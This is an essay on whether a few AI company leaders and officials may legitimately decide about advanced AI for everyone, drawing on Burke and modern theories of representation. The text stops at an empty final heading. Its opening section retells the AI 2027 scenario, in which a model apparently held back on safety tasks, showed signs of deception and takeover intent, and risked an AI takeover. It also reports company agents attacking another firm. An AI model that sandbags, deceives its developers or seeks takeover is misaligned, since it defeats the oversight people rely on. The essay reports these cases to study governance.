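# Trustee representation and hypothetical consent as grounds for a few people's decisions about advanced AI

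## The claim that a few people may decide about AI for everyone

A small number of company executives and government officials decide how fast to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, what safeguards those systems need and when to deploy them. Serious mistakes could harm people everywhere, and hardly any of those people have a part in the decisions. One defence of this arrangement, which this report calls the trustee claim, draws on an old idea in political thought. A trustee is a representative who serves others' good by using his or her own judgment instead of following their instructions. The trustee claim is that the few act legitimately because they use their judgment for humanity's good and do what people would agree to if they knew enough. It combines a theory of representation with an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that a person has not given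 but would give under stated conditions.

### The Oversight Committee

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates the kind of decision at issue. It describes a leading American company, OpenBrain, whose newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed and relies on them for much of its daily operation, including its cybersecurity. Then staff see signs that the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its performance on some safety tasks improves when testers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect a good deal about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, since the probes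 give false alarms and OpenBrain's staff cannot rule out that every alarm is false. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back off after the staff protest. *AI 2027* mentions no seat on the committee for Congress, for the foreign governments that want a pause, or for anyone else outside the company and the administration.

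The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against them, and that continuing carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

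In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the ten-member committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and the fixes remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises the other ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction and states that it recommends neither course, and a story is no evidence of how a real committee would vote. But it vividly illustrates how few people could decide for everyone on earth, since two changed votes would have reversed the result.

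OpenAI has already made decisions of a related kind. On 18 August 2026 it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models it meant to release. The company gave two reasons. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and tests, checked the safeguards and looked for more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as *Path to Astra* reported the following month.

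The parallel is loose, because OpenAI was resuming training under tighter safeguards, while the Oversight Committee was deciding whether to keep trusting a model that its own safety team suspected of sabotage. But in August, too, OpenAI had written the safety threshold itself and was gathering the evidence it would use to judge its own readiness. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed, but it did not describe any outside body that would have to agree to a restart.

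### Whether a decision is good, and whose it is to make

Suppose that twenty households share a building with an old boiler, and one resident, a heating engineer, replaces it without asking the others and divides the bill by twenty. The new boiler is safer and cheaper to run. Her neighbours can agree that she chose well and still object that the choice was not hers to make. She has a justification, meaning reasons that make a decision good or defensible whoever makes it, but she lacks legitimacy, the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers others. A decision can also be legitimate but poor, as when the residents meet, vote and pick a bad boiler.

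In the story, the Oversight Committee's vote to continue was a disaster. A vote to stop would have been far better for everybody, but it would still have been fair to ask why those ten people held the decision. Similarly, someone might think that OpenAI was right to restart its training run, or right to pause it, and still doubt that the company should have been the one to make either decision.

Some critics of AI companies make this separation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomed the appeal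 but asked whether a body controlled by the industry should make decisions that affect all of humanity. Both questions would remain even if Amodei were right about the pace.

Defenders of the trustee claim want to show that the few have the standing to decide for everyone. This is more ambitious than arguing that only the outcome matters when the stakes are this high, and that a person who can prevent a catastrophe doesn't need authorization. Someone who argues that way gives up on showing that the decision is legitimate.

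### The argument in five premises

The engineer has something to say for herself. There was no time for a meeting, and her neighbours know nothing about boilers anyway. She does know about them, and she wanted only what was best for the building. Anyone there would have agreed to the new boiler if they had understood the state of the old one. So, she concludes, she was entitled to go ahead. Put generally, and applied to AI, her argument runs:

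1. Nobody can ask the public in time, or the public cannot judge the matter.
2. The decision-makers know more than the public does.
3. They aim at humanity's good.
4. Informed people would agree to what they decide.
5. Such agreement, although nobody has actually given it, confers legitimacy.

Therefore the decision-makers act legitimately when they decide for everyone.

Premise 1 explains why the usual sources of authority, such as a vote or a law, are missing. It shows only that no better procedure is available, not why these particular people should decide. Its two halves call for different remedies. If there is too little time, one can try to speed up institutions or slow down the technology, and if people lack competence, one can try to inform them and give them a chance to think. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes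 a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. If such an assembly could meet soon enough and learn enough, premise 1 would be false. Premise 1 is already doubtful in the Oversight Committee's case, because the public has read about the memo and many legislators want to stop, although there is no way for those opinions to affect the ten votes.

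Knowledge and good will, premises 2 and 3, are what qualify a trustee to decide for others. But the knowledge is comparative, and people can know more than everyone else and still know far too little. The committee surely knows more about Agent-4 than a newspaper reader does, yet *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's own staff as barely able to follow the research.

The two credentials also lend some support to premise 4. If someone understands a risk better than I do and wants what is good for me, her choice is some evidence of what I would choose with her information, though she may misjudge what I would put up with. Premise 4 is ambiguous. It could mean that informed people would accept the decision itself, or that they would accept these people as the ones to make it. A resident might be very happy with the boiler but strongly oppose letting the engineer choose things for the building. A defender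 who wants standing, and not just a good result, seems to need the second reading at least as much as the first.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 is a moral principle, so no survey or forecast could confirm it. If the first four premises are true and the fifth is false, the decision-makers have shown that they are likely to choose well and that people would be content with the choice. This is a justification, possibly a very good one, but it does not show that they had the right to make the choice.

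### What AI leaders have said about their right to decide

The full argument is a reconstruction. Few leaders, if any, state all of it. Leaders have said things close to some of its premises, and also things that count against it.

The plainest statement of premise 3 is in OpenAI's Charter, the 2018 document that sets out the company's principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act loyally for another's benefit, such as the trustee of a family fund or the guardian of a child. OpenAI also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it, on terms to be agreed case by case. These are promises of loyalty, but the Charter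 does not name a court or other body through which humanity could enforce them, and it does not claim that the duty gives OpenAI a right to decide.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not repeat the fiduciary sentence when he published *Our principles* in April 2026. He wrote that a handful of companies might come to control superintelligence, that it would be much better for people to hold that power in a decentralised way, and that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". This principle conflicts with the trustee claim, although the word "just" leaves the companies some unspecified share in those decisions. Altman also foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience against AI's dangers. He promised to be open about such changes but did not say who outside the company would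 have to approve them. The Decoder's article *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* found it unclear how the democratic part could work while AI companies spend millions on political lobbying.

Amodei comes closest to the first half of premise 1. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree creature, who needs a full day to say hello. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that because laws take time, companies should meanwhile work together to set their own standards. Both remarks are about speed, and he doesn't call the public unfit to judge in either. He also doesn't conclude that companies should decide alone. The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in the Treebeard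 essay he also demands compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

Amodei's statements about who should ultimately decide are even more democratic. In the September essay he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would give people more time to deliberate. The same month, in an exchange reproduced in Garrison Lovely's newsletter *Obsolete*, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. Amodei said he would, to "the right combination of governments", since a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He then hedged about "handing over" and spoke of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would take years.

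In November Axios reported that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a view they believed was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him and said that his essays constantly stress the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He thereby rejects rule by machines, but he says less about what companies may do before those democratic processes exist. Joint governance would take years, while Amodei expects AI of enormous power within one or two. Lovely infers that Amodei treats democratic involvement as a nice extra for later. That seems ungenerous to someone who is asking for binding laws now, but the gap between the two timelines is real, and the companies will go on deciding until someone closes it.

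Amodei addressed the gap in a second essay on 30 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Common Dreams lists the proposals in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They include a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), reports his view that the public deserves to see Anthropic's thinking, actions and policy advice. A good trustee owes the public this openness, but it gives people much less than a part in the decisions would.

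At one point in the same essay, Amodei sounds very like a trustee. He rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would therefore depend on Anthropic's own judgment. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice if it could not.

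None of these statements offers much support for premises 4 and 5. When Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, he is describing what would be good for people, who might still refuse the risk, as Lovely is sure they would. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who has argued that the decision falls to whoever is there, does not obviously need either premise. But a leader who relies only on superior knowledge and good intentions may well choose correctly and still not have explained why the choice was theirs to make. The heating engineer was in the same position when she had picked a boiler but had not yet mentioned what her neighbours would have said.

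## Burke's trustee and the election behind it

The best-known case for letting representatives use their own judgment comes from Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, in which he thanked the voters who had just elected him to the House of Commons. Burke, an Irish-born writer and politician, gave the speech on 3 November 1774. He barely knew Bristol, then Britain's second port. Local merchants had nominated him after voting had begun, and he had hurried to the city to campaign. He won one of its two seats in a close contest. The other went to Henry Cruger, a radical by the standards of the day. Cruger spoke first and seemed to say that voters should be able to bind their members with instructions, and Burke used his own speech to disagree.

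### What a member owes his voters

Burke thought a member of Parliament should stay in close touch with his constituents, give their wishes "great weight" and their opinions "high respect", and sacrifice his own rest and pleasures to theirs. He must always put their interest before his own. But he may not hand over his judgment, because he owes them that too, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

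Cruger thought that a member's will should give way to the will of the voters. Burke agreed that it should if government were only a matter of will, but he thought lawmaking was a matter of reason and judgment. He objected that instructions settle a question before anyone has heard the arguments. If members had to follow them, one set of men would deliberate while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, decided. Burke added that nothing in the law of the land required a member to obey mandates against his conscience.

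Burke also saw Parliament as an assembly of one nation with one interest, "that of the whole". Binding instructions, he thought, would suit a congress of ambassadors, each protecting one party's interests against all the others. Once Bristol had chosen its man, he was a member of Parliament and no longer the member of Bristol. If the city wanted something plainly bad for the rest of the country, he should not help the city get it.

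All this requires a common interest that members can find, and a way to know what is good for a town without asking the people who live there. Burke thought that both existed. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke saw interests as few, mostly economic, and "unattached" to particular people. The agricultural interest, for example, was more than whatever farmers happened to want. Judge (1999), in *Representation in Westminster in the 1990s*, concludes that if a town's interest is an objective fact, the member can see it as well as the voters can, and he may pursue it, in Burke's phrase, "even against your opinions". Burke believed that a "natural aristocracy" could do this well, and that ordinary people should state their wants in general terms and leave the details to "skilful workmen" in the Commons.

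Many later politicians have found Burke's view hopelessly out of date. Judge quotes Michael McNair-Wilson, a Conservative member, who told the Commons in 1987 that Burke spoke when most people were illiterate and could scarcely claim to be informed, but that the public could now judge questions of its own safety as well as Parliament could. A defender of the trustee claim could reply that if Burke's view suited a public that knew little about government, it might also suit a public that knows little about how to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its developers.

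### The election

Roughly half of the Bristol speech defends the right of the people who elected Burke to vote. People rarely quote this part, but the classic defence of the independent representative comes directly after it. Matthew Brickdale, the losing candidate, wanted to throw out more than two thousand votes because, he claimed, the men who cast them were not entitled to vote. Burke said that he could not thank the voters for their favour without defending "the right you have to confer such a favour". He accused Brickdale of attempting a "massacre of Suffrages" and teased him at length for courting these men's votes and then calling them usurpers. Brickdale petitioned the Commons, where a committee found for Burke.

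Burke had no doubt that his seat came from the freemen of Bristol. But he said that a member's judgment and conscience are "a trust from Providence" and do not come from his constituents' pleasure, or even from the law and the constitution. This line looks more useful to a trustee without voters, since the head of an AI company could say the same about her own conscience, but it describes only where judgment comes from.

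Burke also expected to answer to his constituents. Judge quotes him calling every general election "a day of judgement" for the representative, on which he accounts for how he has used his talents. In Burke's theory, voters use elections to check whether a member has been neglecting their interest out of corruption or incompetence, not to choose policies. Burke held that a lasting disagreement between a member and the people was inconsistent with true representation. If both can see where the people's interest lies, their failure to agree over time is a sign that something has gone wrong.

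Burke had gone against the wishes of many of his Bristol constituents, on trade with Ireland among other things, and by the 1780 election it was obvious that he could not win there again, so he withdrew from the poll. One can believe that he was right about Ireland and still think that the voters were entitled to drop him. He lost little power, because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat, and he stayed in the Commons until 1794. He had first entered it in a similar way, as member for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as their landlord wished. Burke's practice was therefore much less democratic than his language at Bristol, and he had a separate theory about how Parliament could represent people who had no vote.

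### Rehfeld's three questions

Political theorists usually contrast the trustee with the delegate, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, simply follows the constituents' expressed preferences. Andrew Rehfeld, in "Representation Rethought" (2009), argued that this contrast runs three questions together:

- Whose good does the representative seek, that of the whole or that of some part?
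- Whose judgment determines what would serve that good, the representative's own or somebody else's?
- How responsive is the representative to sanctions, such as the loss of office?

In a famous speech, Burke described an ideal member who seeks the good of the whole, relies on his own judgment and does not bend to threats. A representative can have some of these traits without the others. A trade union's negotiator, for example, seeks the good of one side only but still uses her own judgment about tactics. Since each trait can be present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of representative, most of them familiar.

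| Good sought | Whose judgment | Response to sanctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole | Own | Weak | A constitutional judge with life tenure |
| The whole | Own | Strong | A public-spirited president who wants a second term |
| The whole | Others' | Weak | A tenured civil servant who applies a minister's policy |
| The whole | Others' | Strong | A legislator who thinks voters know the national interest best and fears losing her seat |
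| A part | Own | Weak | An unpaid campaigner for hospital patients |
| A part | Own | Strong | A union negotiator who must win a yearly vote |
| A part | Others' | Weak | A retiring legislator who still votes as his district asks |
| A part | Others' | Strong | A member who obeys his town's instructions in order to keep his seat |

The types are simplified, and real people move between them. Even people who rely on their own judgment may not think independently. Judge reports Philip Cowley's research on votes in which British parties let members follow their consciences. Party was still the best predictor of how members voted, and on some questions members of the same party were more united than when their leaders had told them how to vote. They may all have been sincere. People who work together, in a party or a company, tend to reach similar judgments, and each can still feel independent.

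Among the people who make decisions about advanced AI, an elected president is supposed to seek the good of the whole country and mostly uses her own judgment. She has to worry about voters in her first term, but much less in her last. An official she appoints, like the government employees on the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, is also meant to serve the whole country. But he may have to follow her judgment where it differs from his own, and she can dismiss him if he doesn't. If she lets him use his own judgment, he is closer to Burke's trustee than she is.

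The head of an AI company is harder to place. OpenAI's Charter says that the company's primary duty is to humanity, which would be the good of the whole, but its investors, who are a rather small part, want returns. The chief executive uses his own judgment. He is also quite responsive to sanctions, since a board can dismiss him, investors can take their money elsewhere and engineers can resign. In *AI 2027*, the staff's protest saves OpenBrain's chief executive from removal. But the people who can impose these sanctions are not the people he says he serves. Placing a trustee of humanity properly therefore requires asking who can apply the sanctions, as well as how strongly the trustee responds to them.

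Presidents have a version of this problem. Americans can vote a president out over AI policy, but people in Lagos or Lima can't. A president who faithfully serves the whole United States is still serving only part of humanity. To be a trustee for all of humanity, she would have to give the good of people who can't vote her out the same weight as the good of those who can.

None of the eight types depends on how someone came to hold the position. A founder, a usurper and an elected member could all give Burke's answers to Rehfeld's questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rehfeld had earlier proposed that a person counts as a representative when the relevant audience accepts him as one, which allows for undemocratic representatives. On this account, an AI executive would represent humanity in a descriptive sense if the relevant audience accepted him as humanity's representative,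 but whether he did so legitimately would still be an open question.

### Mansbridge's selection model

Jane Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, replied to Rehfeld by proposing to replace the trustee with a "selection model". In this model, constituents select "gyroscopic" representatives, who rely fairly heavily on their own judgment and respond fairly little to sanctions. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Jane J. Mansbridge* compares them to a ship's gyroscope because they act on steady inner motives and the prospect of re-election does not sway them. Voters want a gyroscopic representative who is "like them", and they sometimes replace one with another who does the job better or comes closer to their preferences.

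In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) argues that voters can put their effort into choosing a representative well, and relatively little into monitoring afterwards, if a candidate already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Mansbridge contrasts this model with the view that representatives and voters have conflicting interests, so voters must rely on monitoring and punishment. Mansbridge thinks the selection model is efficient when representatives face decisions nobody can predict, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly.

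That description fits running an AI company in 2026 as well as it fits any job. Nobody could have written instructions in advance for the week when OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can hardly follow what happens inside a training run, and a rule that made sense in spring may be useless by autumn.

But in Mansbridge's model, people can watch less because they have already chosen carefully. The public never compared candidates to lead OpenAI or Anthropic, and it cannot replace the people who do. Customers and engineers do choose among AI companies, but they are choosing a product or an employer. A person who likes a chatbot has not considered whether its maker should decide how much danger everyone will face. Selection matters more when someone is harder to monitor afterwards, so the features of AI that seem to call for a trustee also make the lack of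 selection more serious.

Rehfeld (2011), in *The Concepts of Representation*, answered that his main disagreements with Mansbridge are conceptual. He prefers several distinct concepts to one complicated concept of representation, and he denies that a category should be rejected merely because it has no real examples. This matters in practice for the trustee claim, because a self-appointed company head may well fall into the same category as Burke in Rehfeld's scheme, while Mansbridge's model excludes her because nobody she claims to represent selected her.

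### Pitkin on departing from people's wishes

A representative who relies on her own judgment will sometimes do what her constituents do not want. Pitkin allows this as long as the representative is not persistently at odds with their wishes and, when she departs from those wishes, gives them a good explanation in terms of their own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an attempt to protect the independence of both sides, so that the representative can act on her own understanding of people's interests and they can still authorise her and hold her to account. Mansbridge's model likewise relies more on representatives explaining their decisions and discussing their reasons with constituents than on punishment.

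AI companies sometimes explain their decisions, as OpenAI did with its August pause, and by Pitkin's standard that counts in their favour. But her standard also requires that the people who receive the explanation be able to act if they find it poor. Burke could explain his position on Ireland to Bristol's voters, and they could vote him out if they were not persuaded. A company that explains a decision to people who have no way to reject it is keeping them informed, which is much better than secrecy but does not meet Pitkin's standard.

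Pitkin's limit would be especially awkward for the Oversight Committee, which could continue with Agent-4 only if it explained why the people demanding a halt are wrong about their own interest. It might be able to do that, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Pitkin for never adequately saying how to identify people's objective interests. Without a way to identify them, it is hard to tell a good explanation from a clever excuse.

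### From Bristol to the AI companies

Burke told his audience "You choose a member indeed" before telling them how the member should behave, so his advice is about someone who has already been chosen. To apply it to AI, a defender has to argue that trustees may act on their own judgment, that these leaders act on their own judgment for everybody's good, and that they are therefore trustees and may act. This is like arguing that because a surgeon may use her own judgment once a patient has agreed to surgery, anyone with a surgeon's skill may operate on people without their agreement.

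A better reply relies on knowledge rather than on the speech. The merchants of Bristol understood trade, so it made sense for them to choose the man who would vote on it. Hardly any voter can tell whether a probe of a neural network is giving a false alarm, and if voters cannot assess the answer or the people offering it, an election may add very little. Countries don't elect their structural engineers or air-crash investigators, and they are surely right not to. On this view, the more technical the question, the less an election matters and the stronger the case for a trustee who knows more.

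The philosopher Michael Fuerstein offers some support for this reply in *Democratic Representatives as Epistemic Intermediaries* (2019). He describes his time on a neighbourhood zoning committee in Minneapolis, which debated a draft city plan. Citizens had submitted 1,682 comments online and more than 250 by email, and he judged that a very large share were poorly informed rants. He points out that people's interests depend on facts they may not know. Taking penicillin is bad for someone who is allergic to it, whatever that person believes, and a factory worker may support a tariff that will leave him worse off. Fuerstein concludes that representatives should sometimes act more like trustees and sometimes more like delegates, depending on which leads to better-informed decisions.

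He also argues that interests depend on desires. A religious believer has an interest in being able to worship because she cares about worship, and even an expert on religion could not know that without consulting her. So the public has to learn from experts, and the people who decide have to learn from the public. One of his examples of policy that is unlikely to serve everyone fairly is technological regulation that consults only industry.

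The decision about Agent-4 involves questions of both kinds. Whether the model is misaligned is a technical question, and how soon DeepCent could catch up is largely one too. How much risk of an AI takeover is worth accepting to keep America's lead is a question of the other kind. Let p be the probability that continuing leads to a takeover, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit of continuing if it does not, with both L and B measured against stopping. On a simple expected-value calculation, continuing is better than stopping when (1 − p)B > pL, or equivalently when p < B/(B + L).

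Suppose all ten members of the committee agree that p is 5%. One of them thinks a takeover would be nine times as bad as keeping the lead would be good. Her limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so she votes to continue. Another thinks it would be ninety-nine times as bad, which makes his limit 1%, so he votes to stop. They agree about the model. More research on Agent-4 might change the 5%, but it would not determine which ratio to use. A person in Lima with no technical knowledge has as much standing as either of them to hold a view about the ratio.

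This is slightly oversimplified. In practice nobody gives the committee an agreed 5%, and when experts disagree as much as OpenBrain's do, how cautious to be is partly a matter of values. Attitudes to risk also depend on facts. Someone who learned what advanced AI might do for her child's illness, or how easily a model might escape control, could become much more or much less willing to accept risk. This is a reason to give people the information and then ask them. It does not show that the experts' own tolerance for risk is the right one, and the executives among them have money and careers at stake.

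A defender could borrow Burke's argument against having one set of people deliberate and another decide. That would happen if experts estimated the danger and some other body chose how much of it to accept. The worry is fair, since a body that saw only a number would decide badly. But the people who decide can hear the experts argue and question them before voting, as legislators already do on drug safety and nuclear power, with mixed results.

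Burke's argument is harder for a company to rely on. On Judge's reading, members of Parliament could find the national interest because they came from places with different interests and heard one another out before deciding, so voters who had missed the discussion could not dictate the result. Burke did not claim that members were technical experts. A company's leadership has no members sent by other places. The Oversight Committee, drawn from one firm and one administration, has the independence that Burke wanted for a member of Parliament but no equivalent of the other members to argue with.

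Unelected government by capable people has had serious defenders, and it might sometimes make better decisions than elected government. Landa and Pevnick (2022), in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, compare it with government by people whom citizens choose in regular elections. They find reasons to prefer elections for the quality of decisions as well as for social peace. If they are right, superior knowledge is an uncertain argument for doing without an election, even when the only aim is to decide well. It is a much better argument for having AI researchers advise the decision-makers on what the probes found and how often such probes are wrong.

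## Acting for people who did not choose you

Most people in eighteenth-century Britain and Ireland had no vote, but Burke believed that a member of Parliament could still represent them. He explained what this required in a January 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe, an old friend in the Irish House of Commons. The letter suits the trustee claim much better than the Bristol speech does, because nobody elected the heads of AI companies.

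### Virtual representation and the Catholics of Ireland

Late in the letter, reprinted in *Select Works of Edmund Burke* (1999), Burke says virtual representation exists where those who act in other people's name share their interests and also feel and want much the same things, "though the trustees are not actually chosen by them". Birmingham, for example, sent no members to Parliament in Burke's time, but other trading towns did, and what suited their merchants usually suited Birmingham's. Shared interests alone don't meet the definition. A landlord and his tenant both gain from a good harvest, but the landlord may still have no idea what the tenant wants.

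Burke thought virtual representation could be even better than actual representation. He argued that voters sometimes choose badly and events can separate an elected member from the people who sent him, but common interest and common feeling are seldom mistaken. This strongly favors the trustee claim, but Burke immediately warned that virtual representation "cannot have a long or sure existence" unless it rests on some actual representation, because the member must have some relation to the people he acts for.

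Burke was writing about Irish Catholics, who had no such relation. The law had kept them out of the Irish Parliament since 1691 and had denied them the vote since 1728, although by his count they were two thirds of the population. Langrishe thought they should enjoy everything under the state without being part of it. In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*, Burke called this a form of civil servitude, however kindly the rulers behaved: "The mildness by which absolute masters exercise their dominion, leaves them masters still." He denied that Catholics had even virtual representation. A century of penal laws had split the country into two peoples with no common interest or sympathy, and one of them held all the power.

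Burke described how Irish Catholics were treated when they could not vote. Between 1761 and 1766, the authorities in parts of Ireland treated local disturbances as conspiracies against the state, so that suspicion would fall on respectable Catholics as well as on the rioters. Burke blamed the Catholics' lack of a vote rather than any particular penal law. Candidates for Parliament "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" people who could not vote for them. He had reason to believe that some landlords refused to let land to Catholics at all, because a Protestant tenant could help them at the next election. He also saw plain ignorance, and was sure that thousands of Irish Protestants had never talked with a Catholic, except perhaps a gardener's workman or someone they asked for directions when they were lost. He remembered a great man, and in many ways a good one, who advertised for a Protestant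 blacksmith.

Burke's remedy was modest. He detested the idea of one vote for each person, and he was willing to let the Irish Parliament set a higher property qualification for Catholics than for Protestants. He thought that even on equal terms, Catholic votes would noticeably affect almost no elections in the kingdom. But he expected them to do a great deal of good, because a candidate who has to keep asking people for favours gets to know them and comes to owe them something. In 1793 a very limited number of Catholics gained the vote, though they still could not sit in Parliament.

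The head of an AI company no doubt shares some interests with a farmer in Peru, and she may sincerely care about him. But she never has to ask him for anything. If she is wrong about what he wants, nothing in her work corrects her, and she doesn't suffer for the mistake. On Burke's view, her goodwill might make her a tolerable virtual representative for a while, but nobody should expect that arrangement to last.

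### The American colonies

Seventeen years earlier, defenders of Parliament's right to tax the American colonies had argued that the colonists were virtually represented at Westminster. Burke ridiculed the idea in a speech of March 1775, printed as *Burke's Speech on Conciliation with America*, by going through Parliament's history. Parliament had passed fifteen penal laws against the Welsh, who remained ungovernable until Henry VIII gave them the rights of English subjects and, eight years later, seats in Parliament. Chester also got seats, after its people complained in a petition that Parliament's acts bound them like everyone else and often injured them, although they elected nobody. Durham got seats under Charles II.

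Virtual representation was most likely to work in Chester and Durham, which had elected members all around them, yet Parliament had decided that it was not enough even there. Burke asked whether its "electric force" could pass more easily over the Atlantic. He also answered those who thought that small taxes did the colonists little harm. When a robber takes a trifle from a man on the highway, he said, the loss of twopence is not the main outrage. The engineer's neighbours could make the same objection to a boiler that saved them money.

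Burke did not propose seats for Americans, because he could not see how to make them work across an ocean. Instead he turned to the colonies' own assemblies, which colonists elected at least in part and which had been granting money to the Crown for generations. He faced a version of premise 1, that nobody can ask the public in time, and he responded by looking for the nearest working body that the colonists had chosen, rather than concluding that the people already in charge should decide. For decisions about AI, the nearest equivalents are the governments and legislatures of other countries. Many represent their own people poorly, but most have a better claim to speak for those people than anyone in California has.

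### The East India Company

The closest historical parallel to the trustee claim may be the East India Company, a private trading company that governed a large part of India, whose people had not chosen it. On 1 December 1783, Burke spoke for Charles James Fox's bill to take that government away from the Company. Burke put the Company's subjects at thirty million or more, over four times the population of Great Britain, and its army at sixty thousand men. He said nobody there ate a mouthful of rice without the Company's permission.

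The Company's friends replied that it had a charter and that the bill attacked "the chartered rights of men". Burke freely admitted that the charter was valid and that the Company had paid for it honestly. But he pointed out that Magna Carta is a charter to restrain power, while the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. He then argued in four steps:

- People are naturally equal, so political power over them, or a privilege that shuts them out, is artificial.
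- Whoever holds such a power or privilege must therefore use it, in the end, for their benefit.
- A power that someone holds for the benefit of others is "in the strictest sense a trust".
- Every trust makes its holder accountable, and it ends altogether when he departs substantially from its purposes.

The last step is the difficult one for the trustee claim. A company that describes itself as acting for humanity, as OpenAI does in its Charter, has accepted the third step, and Burke thought that accountability was part of what the word "trust" means. On his view, nobody can claim a trustee's discretion and treat accountability as an optional extra. (Courts have worked out in detail what a trustee in the legal sense owes, which is a separate matter.)

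Burke argued that the East India Company should account to Parliament, because Parliament had granted its power. He said Parliament had sold its authority but could not sell its duty to control how the Company used it. Burke wanted Parliament to supervise the Company on behalf of the people of India, who had chosen neither and had no part in the arrangement.

Before Burke would interfere with the East India Company's charter, he wanted proof that the abuse was great and habitual, that it affected something important, and that the Company could not cure it as it stood. He thought he had that proof. He did not argue that merchants are unfit to govern, since he had known some with the abilities of great statesmen, as well as statesmen with the minds of pedlars. An AI executive can therefore accept his argument without admitting to greed or incompetence.

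Unlike the East India Company, an AI company collects no taxes and has no army, and no parliament ever sold it the power to endanger people. But Burke's argument depends on some people holding power over others, and he extended it even to power that seems to come from no human source, such as a king's. That counts against a defender who says there is no trust to account for if nobody granted the power. Exposing people to a risk is less clearly a form of power over them. It probably is one when the risk is death and they cannot avoid it, since even a tax collector cannot usually impose that on anyone.

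Burke's four conditions are harder to apply to AI. Parliament could wait until the Company's abuses had become habitual because India would survive them. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible, waiting for habitual abuse may be too late. A defender of AI companies can fairly reply that none has a record like the Company's in India. That is a good reason not to confiscate them today, but it doesn't justify leaving them unsupervised, because in Burke's view they would be accountable from the start.

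The bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. George III disliked the ministers who had introduced it and saw a chance to get rid of them, so he let the Lords know that he opposed the bill. He dismissed the ministers after it failed. The way thirty million people in India were governed therefore depended on a quarrel between a king and his cabinet in London.

### Saward's representative claim

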